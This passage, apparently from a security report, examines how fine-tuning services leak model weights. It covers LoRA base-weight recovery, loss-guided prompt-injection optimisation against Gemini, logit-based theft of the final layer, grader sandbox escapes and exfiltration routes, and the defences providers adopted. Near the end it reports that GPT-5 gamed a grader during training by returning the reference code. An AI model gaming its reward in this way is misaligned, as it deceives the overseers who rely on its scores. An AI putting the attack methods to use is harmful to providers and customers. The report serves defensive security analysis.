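### How well the recovery worked

Horwitz and colleagues built a benchmark from three public models: ViT, which classifies images, Stable Diffusion 1.5, which generates them, and the language model Mistral-7B. They collected 15 LoRA models for each, with two sets for Mistral, one after supervised fine-tuning and one after further preference fine-tuning with DPO. The Stable Diffusion adapters came from Civitai, a public marketplace, so the test included adapters the researchers hadn't trained themselves.

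The table shows the error in the estimated base weights. For each matrix, Horwitz and colleagues took the base-10 logarithm of the average squared error, then averaged the logarithms over all the matrices. A drop of 2 means the typical error in a weight is ten times smaller.

| Source model | Merged models used | One tuned model, unchanged | Average of the merged models | Spectral DeTuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
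| ViT | 5 | −4.6 | −5.2 | −15.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 5 | −6.9 | −7.5 | −17.8 |
| Mistral-7B, supervised | 12 | −8.7 | −9.3 | −16.5 |
| Mistral-7B, DPO | 8 | −9.9 | −10.8 | −22.1 |

For the supervised Mistral models, simple averaging left a typical error of about 0.00002 per weight. Spectral DeTuning reduced it to about 0.000000006. The recovered models also behaved like the originals. Images from the recovered Stable Diffusion model scored 0.009 on a measure of visual difference where 0 means identical, compared with 0.482 for images from the averaged model.

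The rank scheduler accounts for much of this precision. On Stable Diffusion, more than 95% of the layers reached an error of −16 or better with the scheduler, compared with fewer than 40% without it.

The attack is fast because separate machines can work on different matrices at the same time. It recovered Mistral-7B in under five minutes on a cluster of RTX 2080s, consumer graphics cards from 2018.

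### What the attacker gains

An attacker who can use Spectral DeTuning already has several complete models. Each supervised Mistral model typically differed from the base by only about 0.00005 per weight before the attack began. Someone who just wants a capable model can run one of these merged checkpoints as is.

Recovering the exact base model is more useful to an attacker when fine-tuning added something the attacker wants to remove. Horwitz and colleagues worried that if developers used LoRA for safety training and published several versions of the result, an attacker could recover the model from before that training. Customer fine-tuning usually starts from a model that has already been safety-trained, so recovering the base would only undo the customers' changes. The early checkpoints in Amazon's Nova Forge could be an exception. If several customers tuned the same early checkpoint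 with LoRA and their merged models leaked, the recovered base might have few safeguards.

An exact copy of the base model would also make adapters stolen from other customers fully usable. A merged checkpoint might be close enough to the base to run them, but the resulting model would mix one customer's training with another's.

The method needs more models as the adapters' rank rises. In one test with a fixed number of ViT models, raising the rank from 16 to 32 worsened the error from −13.5 to −4.8, which is no better than averaging achieved in the main experiment. A low weight error also doesn't always mean that the recovered model will generate the same text as the original. The DPO versions of Mistral had the lowest error, but the text matched only when the attack used eight models.

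If a provider rounds merged weights to bfloat16, exact recovery should be harder because the changes are no longer exactly low-rank. The gaps between neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are usually far larger than the errors in the last column of the table, so the recovered weights would probably be less precise, though still close to the base model's.

Full fine-tuning breaks the method's assumption. It can change every number in a matrix independently, so the difference between a tuned matrix and the base generally has full rank, and limiting the rank no longer separates the shared part from the customer's part. Horwitz and colleagues call full fine-tuning the most general case and probably the hardest. Nobody seems to have published a way to recover exact base weights from fully fine-tuned checkpoints, though each checkpoint is still a complete model.

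### Defences since 2024

In 2024, Horwitz and colleagues knew of no defence against their attack, Spectral DeTuning. They hoped someone would find a way to train adapters so that an attacker would need an impractically large number of them. No stronger version of the attack seems to have appeared since, but at least one group has designed a defence with Spectral DeTuning in mind.

*LoREnc* (Ahn, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for a company that puts a base model and several adapters on customers' phones, where anyone can inspect the files. The method removes the largest pieces of each base matrix, usually four, and stores what remains on the phone. It adds the missing pieces to every authorised adapter, then splits each adapter in two. One part stays in ordinary storage, and the other serves as a key in secure hardware. When the phone runs the model, it adds both parts of the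 adapter to the stored matrix, which gives the same result as the original base plus the original adapter.

The tuned models work as before with the keys, and the overhead on a smartphone is under 1%. The base model is useless without them, as Llama 3's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rises by 8,793. This damage shows how much the largest pieces matter, and PiSSA puts the same kind of pieces in an adapter.

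Ahn and colleagues also ran Spectral DeTuning against the protected files. The recovered weights stayed far from the originals even as the number of adapters grew. Two simpler ways of choosing the key, one of them random, did not stop the attack.

The protection is weaker against someone willing to retrain the damaged model. The protected version of Stable Diffusion scored 0.118 for how well its images matched their prompts, down from 0.267. Fine-tuning on 100,000 samples raised the score to 0.231, recovering about three quarters of the lost performance. Ahn and colleagues describe this as "far below the original", which seems to overstate how well their method resists retraining.

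They claim only practical resistance, not the guarantees of ordinary encryption, and their analysis does not cover stolen keys. An attacker who obtained the keys for several adapters could rebuild several merged models from the same base, which is the input Spectral DeTuning requires.

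## What the training interface reports back

While a fine-tuning job runs, the provider sends progress metrics to the customer. The provider computes them by running the model on text the customer chose, so they also contain information about the model. Researchers have used these metrics to attack Google's Gemini models, but apparently nobody has used them to recover weights.

### Why a service reports losses

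In supervised fine-tuning, the loss for one example depends on the probabilities that the model gives to the tokens of the correct answer. For a prompt x and an answer with tokens y₁ to yₙ,

loss = −Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

A token's logprob is the logarithm of its probability, and the loss is the sum of the logprobs with the sign reversed. Suppose the model gives the three tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The logprobs are −0.69, −1.39 and −0.22, and the loss is 2.30, or 0.77 per token. Accuracy is coarser because it ignores how much probability the model gave each token.

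Customers need these figures because they can't inspect the model itself. A falling loss shows that the model is learning, and one that jumps around suggests that the learning rate is too high. Customers can also supply validation examples, which the service scores but doesn't train on. If the training loss keeps falling while the validation loss rises, an earlier checkpoint may work better.

Many providers limit the logprobs they return at inference. Labunets, Pandya and colleagues (2025) note in *Fun-tuning* that a few companies returned logprobs for the whole vocabulary, OpenAI returned them for the 20 most probable tokens, and others returned none. A training loss, by contrast, covers any answer the customer writes, including one the model would almost never give, so fine-tuning can reveal information that the provider withholds at inference.

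### Using a training job to measure the base model

Ordinary training changes the weights after every batch, so most of the losses in a job come from a model that differs slightly from the base model. Labunets and colleagues avoided this by setting the learning rate close to zero. Google's Gemini API returned the same losses for the same data at any learning rate between about 10⁻⁴⁵ and 10⁻¹³, which suggests that the weights hardly changed. The job therefore measured the probability the base model assigned to each answer.

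Google hadn't published its loss formula, so the researchers compared the losses with average logprobs from Google's Vertex AI. They assumed that both services ran the same model. As answers grew longer, the loss and the total logprob grew in step, and the gap between them stayed nearly constant for a given prompt. This led them to propose that

reported loss = K(x) − Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

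where K(x) depends only on the prompt. One possible explanation for K is that Google also scored the prompt's own tokens. Across ten questions, the correlation between losses and logprobs came close to perfect for long answers.

Short answers gave a noisier signal. In another test, the researchers made ten slightly different versions of a question and picked the one with the lowest loss. That version was usually among the best few by logprob, but not always the best. That accuracy is good enough for a search that makes thousands of comparisons.

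Google's software also shuffled the examples, so a job with 1,000 examples returned 1,000 losses in an unknown order. But it used the same shuffle for every dataset of a given size, so the researchers had to work it out only once per size. They submitted one prompt with a series of increasingly wrong answers, whose losses should rise from one answer to the next. Sorting the returned losses recovered the shuffle with about 7–8% of positions wrong.

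### What the attack achieved

Labunets and colleagues used the losses to improve prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a web page, email or other document that a model reads for a user. They took 40 examples from PurpleLlama, a Meta security benchmark, and used the losses to choose among variations of each. As a control, they ran the same search with random numbers in place of the losses.

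| Gemini model used in the search | Gemini model attacked | Original injection | Random numbers | Real losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 Pro | 1.0 Pro | 42.5% | 61.3% | 82.0% |
| 1.5 Flash | 1.5 Flash | 27.5% | 43.8% | 65.3% |
| 1.0 Pro | 1.5 Flash | 29.5% | 45.0% | 56.0% |
| 1.0 Pro | 2.0 Flash | 45.5% | 82.5% | 86.5% |
| 1.5 Flash | 1.0 Pro | 39.5% | 71.5% | 72.0% |
| 1.5 Flash | 1.5 Pro | 31.5% | 55.5% | 60.5% |
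| 1.5 Flash | 2.0 Flash | 48.0% | 85.5% | 89.0% |

The leak accounts for only part of the 65% and 82% success rates, because trying random variations also helped a great deal. Using the real losses added about 21 percentage points to the success rate in each direct attack.

The evidence that the leak helps against other models is weaker. Injections developed on 1.5 Flash worked 72% of the time on 1.0 Pro, but those from the random search did almost as well. On 2.0 Flash, using the losses raised the success rate by about four points, within the margin of error. The researchers suggest that 2.0 Flash may simply be better at following instructions, including injected ones.

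Each injection took 90 training jobs, or about 15 hours on 1.0 Pro and 60 hours on 1.5 Flash. Google charged nothing for the jobs, and the whole set of attacks cost less than $10.

### Google's fix

The researchers told Google about the problem in November 2024. In early April 2025, Google raised the minimum allowed learning rate from about 10⁻⁴⁵ to 10⁻³ and the minimum batch size from one example to four.

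With the higher learning rate, each batch changes the model, so only the first batch's loss, which the system calculates before making any change, describes the base model. The minimum batch size limits what that loss reveals, because the service reports only the average for the batch.

In the researchers' own example of increasingly wrong answers, four losses were 16.08, 41.72, 57.49 and 75.69. Their average is 47.75, and endless other sets of four numbers have the same average. The attack also depends on small differences. Suppose a better variation lowers one loss by 0.4. In a batch of four, the average falls by only 0.1. If the other three losses each typically vary by about 1, together they move the average by about

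√3 / 4 ≈ 0.43

which is enough to drown out the improvement.

Averaging doesn't conceal an example's loss if all four examples in the batch are identical, so a provider would also have to reject duplicates. Even without that rule, Google's two limits together make the attack much slower. The original search used up to 1,000 losses from each job, or 90,000 from 90 jobs for one injection. If only the first batch of each job gives a clean measurement, collecting 90,000 losses would take 90,000 jobs. Validation data needs a minimum size too, because the average loss over a single validation example is that example's loss.

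Labunets and colleagues compared other providers' settings in April 2025. OpenAI had raised its minimum learning-rate multiplier from about 10⁻³¹ to 10⁻⁵ around January, apparently for its own reasons, but still allowed batches of one. Anthropic's Claude on Amazon Bedrock had a minimum multiplier of 0.1 and set the batch size automatically. The researchers thought similar attacks might have been possible on some other services, but they demonstrated theirs only on Gemini.

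### How logprobs revealed a model's final layer

Whether reported losses could also expose weights is a separate matter. The best evidence comes from two attacks on inference interfaces in 2024.

A language model's last step turns a list of h numbers, called the hidden state, into a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are called logits, and the model converts them into probabilities. If g is the hidden state and W is the final matrix, with one row for each token, the logits are

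z = Wg

A model computes its logits by multiplying its output matrix W by a hidden vector of length h, so every list of logits is a combination of the same h columns of W. A vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens, while h is usually a few thousand. An attacker who collects more than h lists can find h by calculating how many are independent of one another. The same calculation gives W multiplied by an unknown h by h matrix. The attacker can't determine that matrix from logits alone, because the rest of the model could compensate exactly for any change to it.

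Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, did this to OpenAI's models with the company's permission, in the experiment RAND cites. They needed the logprobs of the five most probable tokens and a setting called logit bias, which lets a customer raise or lower the logits of chosen tokens. They raised four tokens at a time into the top five and compared each with the token that ranked first without the bias. Repeating this across the vocabulary gave them all the logits for a prompt, except for an unknown constant added to every one.

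"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" reports a hidden size of 1,024 for OpenAI's ada model and 2,048 for babbage. The researchers extracted the final weight matrix of each, for about $4 and $12 respectively. They also found the hidden size of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI confirmed but asked them not to publish. They estimated that extracting the final matrix of one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost about $2,000, and chose not to do it.

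Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently discovered the same weakness. They measured GPT-3.5 Turbo's hidden size as between 4,600 and 4,650, but put the true figure at about 4,096, reasoning that faulty outputs had inflated the measurement and that developers usually choose powers of two. They considered the leak fairly harmless and saw some benefit in it, because customers could use it to check whether a provider had changed a model without telling them.

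In a 70-billion-parameter model with a hidden size of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 100,000, the final matrix contains about 819 million parameters, only 1.2% of the total. Knowing the hidden size is even less useful, and anyone with an exported adapter can usually read it from the file.

### What providers changed, and what still leaks

OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces after Carlini and colleagues warned them about the attack. The researchers found it about ten times cheaper when customers could use logit bias and see logprobs in the same request, so they suggested forbidding the combination. Removing logprobs entirely doesn't stop the attack, because a customer can raise a token's logit little by little until the model outputs it. The amount needed reveals the gap between that token's original logit and the logit of the token the model chose before.

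Finlayson and colleagues say removing logit bias would be more effective, but customers use it for legitimate purposes such as blocking unwanted words. Providers have restricted these features but not removed them. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) still describes OpenAI's interface as offering both logit bias and the logprob of the most probable token.

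Chen and Gong (2026) show in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* that logit bias can reveal the constant that earlier attacks couldn't determine. Computers round large numbers more coarsely than small ones, so the effect of a given bias on the choice between two tokens can depend on the size of their original logits. An attacker who knows roughly what range two tokens' logits fall in can recover both exactly with at most 52 requests, each returning only the chosen token.

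Chen and Gong tested this on open-weight models and extracted the final matrix of one small model, again up to an unknown change of coordinates. As a defence, they propose subtracting the largest logit from all the others before adding the customer's bias. This removes the extra leak but still allows the older attacks, which need only the differences between logits.

Another defence is to add noise to the logits. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) investigates changing each list of logits slightly without making the model less useful. Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, found that noise protects the last-layer matrix better than the hidden size. In a toy model with a hidden size of 64, the attack still found the right size when the noise was as large as the logits, but the error in the recovered matrix grew in proportion to the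 noise. Carlini and colleagues proposed misleading the attacker instead, and showed how a provider could make a model with a hidden size of 768 appear to have one of 1,024.

Nobody appears to have extended the attack to deeper layers of a production language model. Carlini and colleagues saw "no obvious methodology" for doing so, because the earlier layers aren't simple matrix multiplications. Khilar argues that many deeper weights can't be recovered from outputs at all. In one of his toy models, 1,792 of the 2,048 numbers in a matrix could change without affecting any output.

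Khilar's result rules out recovering the exact original weights, but any weights that always give the same outputs would be just as useful to a thief. The practical protection is that nobody knows an efficient way to find such weights.

### Could training losses do the same job?

A fine-tuning interface meets some of the conditions for extracting a final layer, but not all of them.

| What the attack needs | Inference interfaces in 2024 | Fine-tuning interfaces |
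|---|---|---|
| Scores for tokens the attacker chooses | Yes, through logit bias | Yes, because the customer writes the answers |
| Scores from an unchanged base model | Yes | Shown for Gemini before Google's fix |
| A separate score for each token | Yes | Not demonstrated |
| Precise scores | Yes | Unclear for short answers |
| Millions of scores at low cost | Yes | Not demonstrated |
| A way to reach deeper layers | None known | None known |

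In principle, a customer could pair one prompt with many different one-token answers. If Labunets and colleagues' formula is right, K(x) is the same for every answer, so the difference between two losses would equal the difference between two logits. But training examples often finish with an end-of-answer token. If the service scores that token too, each loss includes a second logprob that depends on the answer, and the difference between losses no longer equals the difference between logits.

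The attack would also need far more losses than a prompt injection does. To find a hidden size of 4,096, an attacker would need the logits of slightly more than 4,096 tokens for slightly more than 4,096 prompts, or about 17 million values. At 1,000 losses per job, that would take about 17,000 jobs. Recovering the whole final matrix, with a vocabulary of 100,000, would take about 410 million values and 410,000 jobs. Google's limits would make both totals far larger.

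Copying the complete model from reported losses looks impractical. If each loss takes up four bytes, a job that returns 1,000 losses gives the customer 4 kilobytes. Copying a 140 GB model would take 35 million such jobs, even if every bit were new information about the weights.

A fine-tuning interface can also reveal something that inference can't, namely how training on one example changes the loss on another. With plain gradient descent, a small learning rate η and full fine-tuning, training on example A changes the loss on example B by about

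−η (g_A · g_B)

Here g_A and g_B are the gradients for the two examples, and the dot means multiplying their corresponding numbers and adding the results. Revealing gradients can be dangerous. Carlini and colleagues cite earlier work that used them to copy a small two-layer network almost exactly. But the customer sees only one sum over billions of products, and the copying methods work only on small networks of a simpler kind. There seems to be no published method for recovering a language model's weights from these sums.

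Recent reviews also suggest that the risk to weights is still hypothetical. In *From Models to Services*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) examined 120 studies of the security of hosted language models. The review links weight extraction to logprobs, and it links fine-tuning interfaces only to customers who train harmful behaviour into a model. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) calls training loss a "previously underexplored information leakage channel", but the attack it describes is Labunets and colleagues' prompt injection.

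These estimates apply only when the provider fixes the loss formula. RAND warns about the case where customers can write their own. Customer-written graders also return numbers, but they score the model's answers and have different risks.

### Useful metrics and leakage

Labunets and colleagues doubt that providers can solve the problem by restricting training settings, because honest customers need the same controls. The best learning rate depends partly on the size of the dataset, and low rates can make training more stable. But providers could ban extreme values without harming honest customers, since a learning rate of 10⁻³⁰ trains nothing. Google's minimum of 10⁻³ is more debatable, because some customers might have a good reason to go lower.

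A provider could also report less detail. A customer choosing among three checkpoints needs only three validation losses, and two decimal places are probably enough. If each loss is an average over 200 examples, a change of 0.4 in one example's loss moves the average by 0.002, which rounding usually hides. The customer would still see whether training was working.

Reporting only an average loss makes it harder for customers to find bad data, because an unusually high loss on one example often means that somebody labelled it wrongly. The provider could list the most suspicious examples without giving their losses, but even a ranking would leak some information, since the search for prompt injections used the losses mainly to rank variations. Customers who write their own training loops have a stronger case for getting detailed figures, because their programs may need the loss after every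 batch. For them, the provider may have to rely on limiting the number of jobs and watching for suspicious ones, such as jobs with a tiny learning rate and 1,000 nearly identical examples.

Hiding the metrics does little to protect a customer's training data, because a tuned model can reveal it in the text it generates. Sun, Zemour and colleagues (2023), in *Does fine-tuning GPT-3 with the OpenAI API leak personally-identifiable information?*, tuned a GPT-3 model on emails from the energy company Enron and recovered 256 pieces of personal or company information from 1,800 responses. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, studied datasets collected from many people, one of them malicious. On one open-weight model, they could extract 2.4% of other people's questions almost word for word, and 8.8% after planting fifty examples. This attack mainly threatens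 customers who gather training data from the public, since a provider normally keeps different customers' datasets apart. Losses would help with a related attack that tests whether a particular text was in the training data. *LoRA-Leak* (2025) left closed models out of its experiments partly because their interfaces didn't provide the loss on chosen inputs. A fine-tuning job can provide it, but normally only for the base model or the customer's own tuned models, not for another customer's.

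## Customer-written graders in reinforcement fine-tuning

In reinforcement fine-tuning, the grader can be a program the customer writes, and it may run thousands of times during one job. The program receives the model's answers and the customer's data, but not the weights. The danger to the base weights depends on where the program runs and what it could reach from there.

### The training loop

A reinforcement job repeats three operations. The service samples several answers to each prompt, runs the grader to score them, and updates the weights. OpenAI's guide to reinforcement fine-tuning calls the last operation a policy-gradient update but doesn't give a formula. In a simple version, the service samples k answers, y₁ to yₖ, to a prompt x, and the grader gives them scores r₁ to rₖ. Each answer's advantage is its score minus the average:

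Aᵢ = rᵢ − (r₁ + … + rₖ) / k

The update then moves the weights in the direction that increases

Σ Aᵢ log P(yᵢ | x)

Suppose four answers score 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The average is 0.5, so the advantages are 0.5, 0, 0 and −0.5. The update raises the first answer's probability and lowers the last one's. If all four answers score 0, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing, which is why OpenAI warns that the method can't help a model that never succeeds at the task.

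OpenAI's guide includes the metrics from one step of a real job. The token counts imply that the service graded 501 training answers in that step. Sampling took 227 seconds, training 402 and validation 102. The job had 20 steps, so if the others were similar, the service called the grader about 10,000 times.

Sampling is inference, so the job needs the current weights for both sampling and training. A provider that samples and trains on separate machines has to send the new weights to the sampling machines after every step, although with LoRA it can send just the adapter.

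### What a grader receives and returns

Besides graders written as code, OpenAI's *Graders* describes ones that check for exact text matches, measure text similarity, or use a second model to score answers according to written instructions. Customers can combine several scores with an arithmetic formula.

A Python grader is a function that takes the model's output, including any tool calls, and the current row of the customer's dataset, which might contain a reference answer. It returns a number, normally between 0 and 1, and OpenAI replaces errors and invalid numbers with a zero.

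A deliberately false score can't do much harm to the base weights, because the training formula uses it only as a multiplier. The customer might spoil its own model or teach it something harmful, and OpenAI tries to catch harmful training by testing each finished model in 13 safety categories. A customer also can't reward the model for reciting its weights, because the model computes with them but can't read them as text.

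### Python graders in the provider's sandbox

OpenAI and Microsoft each run Python graders in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate a program from everything outside it. OpenAI calls its sandbox "remote", which suggests that it is separate from the training machines. Microsoft sets the same limits as OpenAI, except that it allows one processor core instead of two.

| Limit | What it prevents | What it leaves |
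|---|---|---|
| 256 kB of code | Uploading a large program or extra libraries | Attacks on the sandbox itself, which may need little code |
| No network access | Sending data out, or connecting to the provider's internal systems | Returning data through scores and error messages |
| 2 GB of memory and 1 GB of disk | Exhausting the machine, or holding a whole large model | Reading something small, such as an access key |
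| One or two processor cores | Slowing down other customers' jobs | Slower versions of the same computation |
| Two minutes per run | Long computations | Thousands of short ones |

The time limit applies to each run, so a grader could use about two weeks of computing time over the 10,000 runs in OpenAI's example. OpenAI also lets customers test a grader on made-up inputs, so an attacker could experiment without starting a job.

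Blocking the network is the most useful of these limits, but the sandbox still has to return a score, which takes up 8 bytes in Python's usual number format. An attacker who could see each score exactly would need 17.5 billion scores to send out a 140 GB model, but only a handful to send out a 32-byte access key.

Error messages can carry more information. If a grader fails too often, OpenAI stops the job and shows the customer some of the tracebacks, which are reports of where in the code each error occurred. A grader can write its own error messages, so it can put anything it has read into a traceback. Usually the customer already has this data, but it becomes a leak if the sandbox contains something it shouldn't, such as the provider's credentials or another customer's files. A provider could show only the type of error and the line number, but that would make it harder for honest customers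 to fix their mistakes.

Both companies offer the same 16 libraries in the same fixed versions. OpenAI labels its set 8 May 2025. Fixed versions keep the scoring consistent, but they also preserve any security flaws found since. A customer would gain little from a library flaw, because they can already run any Python code in the sandbox. Out-of-date versions of the operating system or the sandbox software would be much more dangerous, and neither company lists which versions of those it uses.

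OpenAI's simpler graders may need more care than the Python ones. They are faster because OpenAI runs them "local to the training loop". Customers can't supply code for these graders, but OpenAI's software has to process customers' text next to the training loop. One similarity measure uses the RapidFuzz library, which is also available in the Python sandbox. A flaw in RapidFuzz would be almost useless to an attacker inside the sandbox but might help one next to the training loop.

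The provider's software also has to interpret the formula for combining scores. OpenAI allows only five operators and eight functions, such as a minimum or a square root. This restriction is sensible because software that treated the formula as ordinary Python would run any code the customer put in it.

### Escapes from similar sandboxes

No one appears to have publicly reported an escape from a fine-tuning grader, but researchers have broken out of other systems that run untrusted code. In September 2021, Palo Alto Networks described Azurescape, a set of weaknesses in Azure Container Instances, a Microsoft service that runs customers' programs in isolated packages called containers. Microsoft was still using a 2016 version of a standard container tool, which had known flaws. The researchers escaped their container and then took control of a cluster that also ran other customers' containers.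 Microsoft fixed the weaknesses and reported no sign that attackers had used them.

Judge0 is closer to a grader. It is an open-source system that runs and checks submitted programs, for example in programming courses. In April 2024, Tanto Security disclosed flaws that let a submitted program escape the sandbox and take full control of the host machine.

A third case ended better for the provider. In July 2025, the Dutch company Eye Security reported that it had gained administrator rights inside the Python sandbox of Microsoft's Copilot. It found nothing valuable inside and no way to escape the sandbox.

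A provider's sandbox may fail, so it matters what an attacker could reach after escaping it. If graders run on machines that hold no weights, under a service identity that can't read any, an escape might expose other customers' graders and data, but the attacker would need a second flaw to reach the base weights. If the sandbox shares a machine with the training program, a single flaw could be enough to expose them.

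### Graders in the customer's own account

Amazon keeps customers' grading code out of the training system. AWS's *GraderConfig* lists only one type of grader for Bedrock: a function on AWS Lambda, Amazon's service for running short programs on demand. According to AWS's *Setting up reward functions for Amazon Nova models*, the function receives the conversation, an identifier and extra fields such as a reference answer. It returns an overall score and, optionally, separate measures such as accuracy. If a customer wants a model to do the scoring, Bedrock's web console turns the customer's grading instructions into a Lambda function too.

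A customer's own Lambda function can run for up to 15 minutes and call outside services. It has the permissions of a role in the customer's AWS account, so an attacker who hijacked it could use those permissions, perhaps to read the customer's files or run up a bill, and the customer would bear the loss. An attacker who escaped from Lambda itself would threaten other Lambda users, but would still have to break into a different service to reach Nova's weights.

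AWS's *Amazon Bedrock adds reinforcement fine-tuning* says that data "remains within the secure AWS environment" throughout. This is true only if the customer's grading function keeps the data there. A function that calls an outside service can send the model's answers and the training data to that service.

Microsoft's endpoint graders let the customer run the grader anywhere. According to *Agentic Reinforcement fine-tuning*, Microsoft's guide to a private preview, the service sends each answer to a web address the customer chooses. The request contains the model's output, the whole dataset row and an identifier, and the grader returns a single number. Microsoft limits each request to 1 MB and waits up to ten minutes for the score. If the call fails, the service retries up to three times and then discards the answer.

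With an endpoint grader, the provider doesn't have to isolate any customer code, but it does have to send requests to an address the customer chose. A malicious customer could enter the address of one of the provider's internal systems and use the training service to reach a machine that outsiders can't. This well-known attack is called server-side request forgery. To prevent it, the provider has to check where every request will actually go.

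Endpoint graders also give the training service a route to the internet. Microsoft advises customers to build endpoints that can handle 50 requests a second. If each request were the maximum size of 1 MB, that would be 50 MB a second, enough to send out a 140 GB model in about 47 minutes. An intruder would first have to break into the training system and put the weights into the requests, but would not need to find another way to get them out.

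Ordinary grading needs much less capacity. In OpenAI's example job, the visible part of an answer averaged about 46 tokens, or perhaps 200 bytes, because the model spent almost all its tokens on reasoning. At 501 answers per 12-minute step, the visible text totals roughly 500 kB an hour, close to RAND's example limit of 400 kB. Dataset rows and longer answers would add to this, but a provider could still set a cap far below 50 MB a second. It could also send the requests through a separate relay that accepts only text in the expected format, so that the training machines never connect directly to the internet.

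### Tools and model-written code

Microsoft's preview also lets the model use the customer's tools during training, such as a search of the customer's records. OpenAI's Agent RFT product has the same two features. In the talk *Fine Tuning the Enterprise*, OpenAI employees Zi and Hang say this was the first time OpenAI had let its models interact with the outside world during training.

A tool's reply can do more than a score because it is text, up to 1 MB on Microsoft's service, that is added to the model's input. A malicious reply could mislead the model as a prompt injection does. But the model can act only through its tools, so if the customer supplied all of them, the damage should stay in the customer's systems.

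The model can disrupt the grader, because graders for coding tasks often have to run programs that the model wrote. *Agent Reinforcement Fine Tuning* (Hang and Zhou, 2025) describes how Cognition, which makes the coding assistant Devin, started a separate virtual machine for every attempt. This stopped commands in one attempt from affecting another.

Another customer in Hang and Zhou's talk trained GPT-5 to write fast programs for graphics chips. Early in training, the customer found seven ways the model was earning high scores without doing the job, such as returning the reference code. The customer then used a second model to detect all seven and score them zero, and added an automatic check that each program existed and ran.

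Those tricks only corrupted the scores. But training rewards whatever raises the score, which could include changing the grader's files if the grader is badly isolated. When the grader runs on the customer's own endpoint, the provider's sandbox doesn't protect it. The customer has to build its own sandbox, which Cognition could do but a small company with one engineer might not be able to.

### A training loop on the customer's machine

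Thinking Machines' Tinker leaves the whole loop to the customer. Microsoft's *Outcome-driven learning systems* (2026) describes a "Tinker-style" service with three basic operations:

- sample generates answers from the current model.
- forward_backward runs examples through the model and calculates gradients.
- optim_step uses the gradients to change the weights.

The customer's program requests answers from the model, scores them on the customer's own machine, and sends them back with numbers that set how strongly training should encourage or discourage each one. It then requests an update. Microsoft's chips generate the answers, compute the gradients and apply the update, so the customer never needs to hold the weights, the gradients or the optimizer state.

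With this arrangement, the provider has no grading code to contain, and it doesn't have to contact an address the customer chose, because the customer's program makes all the calls. A request can still contain malicious numbers or tokens, which the provider has to check as it would any other input. Microsoft's servers also still process the training examples, because every training call has to include the ones it uses. When Microsoft says that customers "keep the data and the loop", the data they keep is the stored dataset.

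A customer who writes the training loop also has much more freedom to measure the model. Google's fix for the Gemini attack relied on every batch changing the weights, but this customer can call forward_backward repeatedly without calling optim_step to update the weights. If the service returns the losses, they are all measurements of the unchanged base model.

Customers can alter the loss as well. Microsoft gives the example of ECHO, a technique that also trains the model to predict what its tools will return. In simplified form, the new loss is

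L = L(actions) + λ L(tool replies)

where λ sets how much the predictions count. Microsoft describes adding this to the loop as a one-line change.

RAND's warning about loss functions applies when the customer's formula can refer to the weights directly. ECHO's formula needs only token probabilities. If a service accepts only tokens and a number for each one, the customer cannot request a weight. Running the customer's own loss code next to the model might make such a request possible.

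None of this matters much for the models Microsoft has in mind, which are mostly small and open. For a closed model, Amazon's arrangement looks safer than the other two because the untrusted code runs outside the training system, the provider knows which service its requests are going to, and the customer gets no new way to measure the base model. But the answers and training data pass through an account that the customer has to secure.

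### Availability at the end of 2026

OpenAI's self-serve reinforcement fine-tuning has probably ended, ahead of its other types of fine-tuning. It supported only o4-mini, which OpenAI had scheduled to shut down on 23 October 2026. By 18 November, OpenAI no longer listed o4-mini among its upcoming shutdowns, which suggests the shutdown went ahead. OpenAI also planned to close Evals, a separate product that used the same graders to test models, on 30 November.

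Some Agent RFT customers trained GPT-5 instead, but OpenAI is due to shut down that model and its tuned versions on 11 December.

Microsoft moved reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 out of preview in May 2026, as Brady reported, but customers still needed approval to use it. In June, endpoint graders were still in private preview. At that time, Microsoft expected to retire the base GPT-5 model on 6 February 2027 and listed no separate date for tuned versions. Amazon launched its reinforcement fine-tuning service with one model, Nova 2 Lite, and promised to add others.

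## Customer containers and imported models on training platforms

A grader needs only the model's answers, so a provider can run it separately from the weights. A custom training job has to load a model, read data and save the result, and on general machine-learning platforms the customer writes the program that does this. Security researchers have used such jobs, and models they uploaded themselves, to reach other models and data on several platforms. The platform had usually given their code an account with broad permissions, so they seldom had to break out of a container.

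### How loading a model can run code

A platform that accepts a customer's container runs whatever program is inside. The cloud security company Wiz wrote in *SAPwned* (2024) that "AI training requires running arbitrary code by definition."

An imported model looks more like data than a container does, but loading one can also run code. Many Python tools save models in a format called pickle. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and those instructions can call any Python function. *Pickle in the Middle* (Hadad, 2026) explains that this code runs as soon as a program opens the file, before the program can check what it has loaded.

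A model may also come with its own Python files. Running a model requires code that implements its layers, and standard libraries don't yet support newly invented kinds of layer, so developers publish the code with the weights, as DeepSeek did for its R1 model. If the user turns on a setting called trust_remote_code, the Transformers library will run that code with all of the user's privileges.

*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) analysed around 45,000 repositories with custom code on five model-sharing platforms. Hugging Face alone hosted about 2.1 million models, so most models don't need such code. However, *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that nearly half of the 60 most popular text-generation models on Hugging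 Face required it.

Leaving the setting off doesn't always block custom code. Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, reported three flaws in Diffusers, another Hugging Face library. The flaws let a malicious repository run code on any machine that loaded a model from it.

### What a container doesn't control

A container stops a program from seeing the files and processes of other programs on the same machine, but it doesn't control what the program may request over the network. A training job usually has to request something, such as a dataset from cloud storage, so the platform gives the job a service identity.

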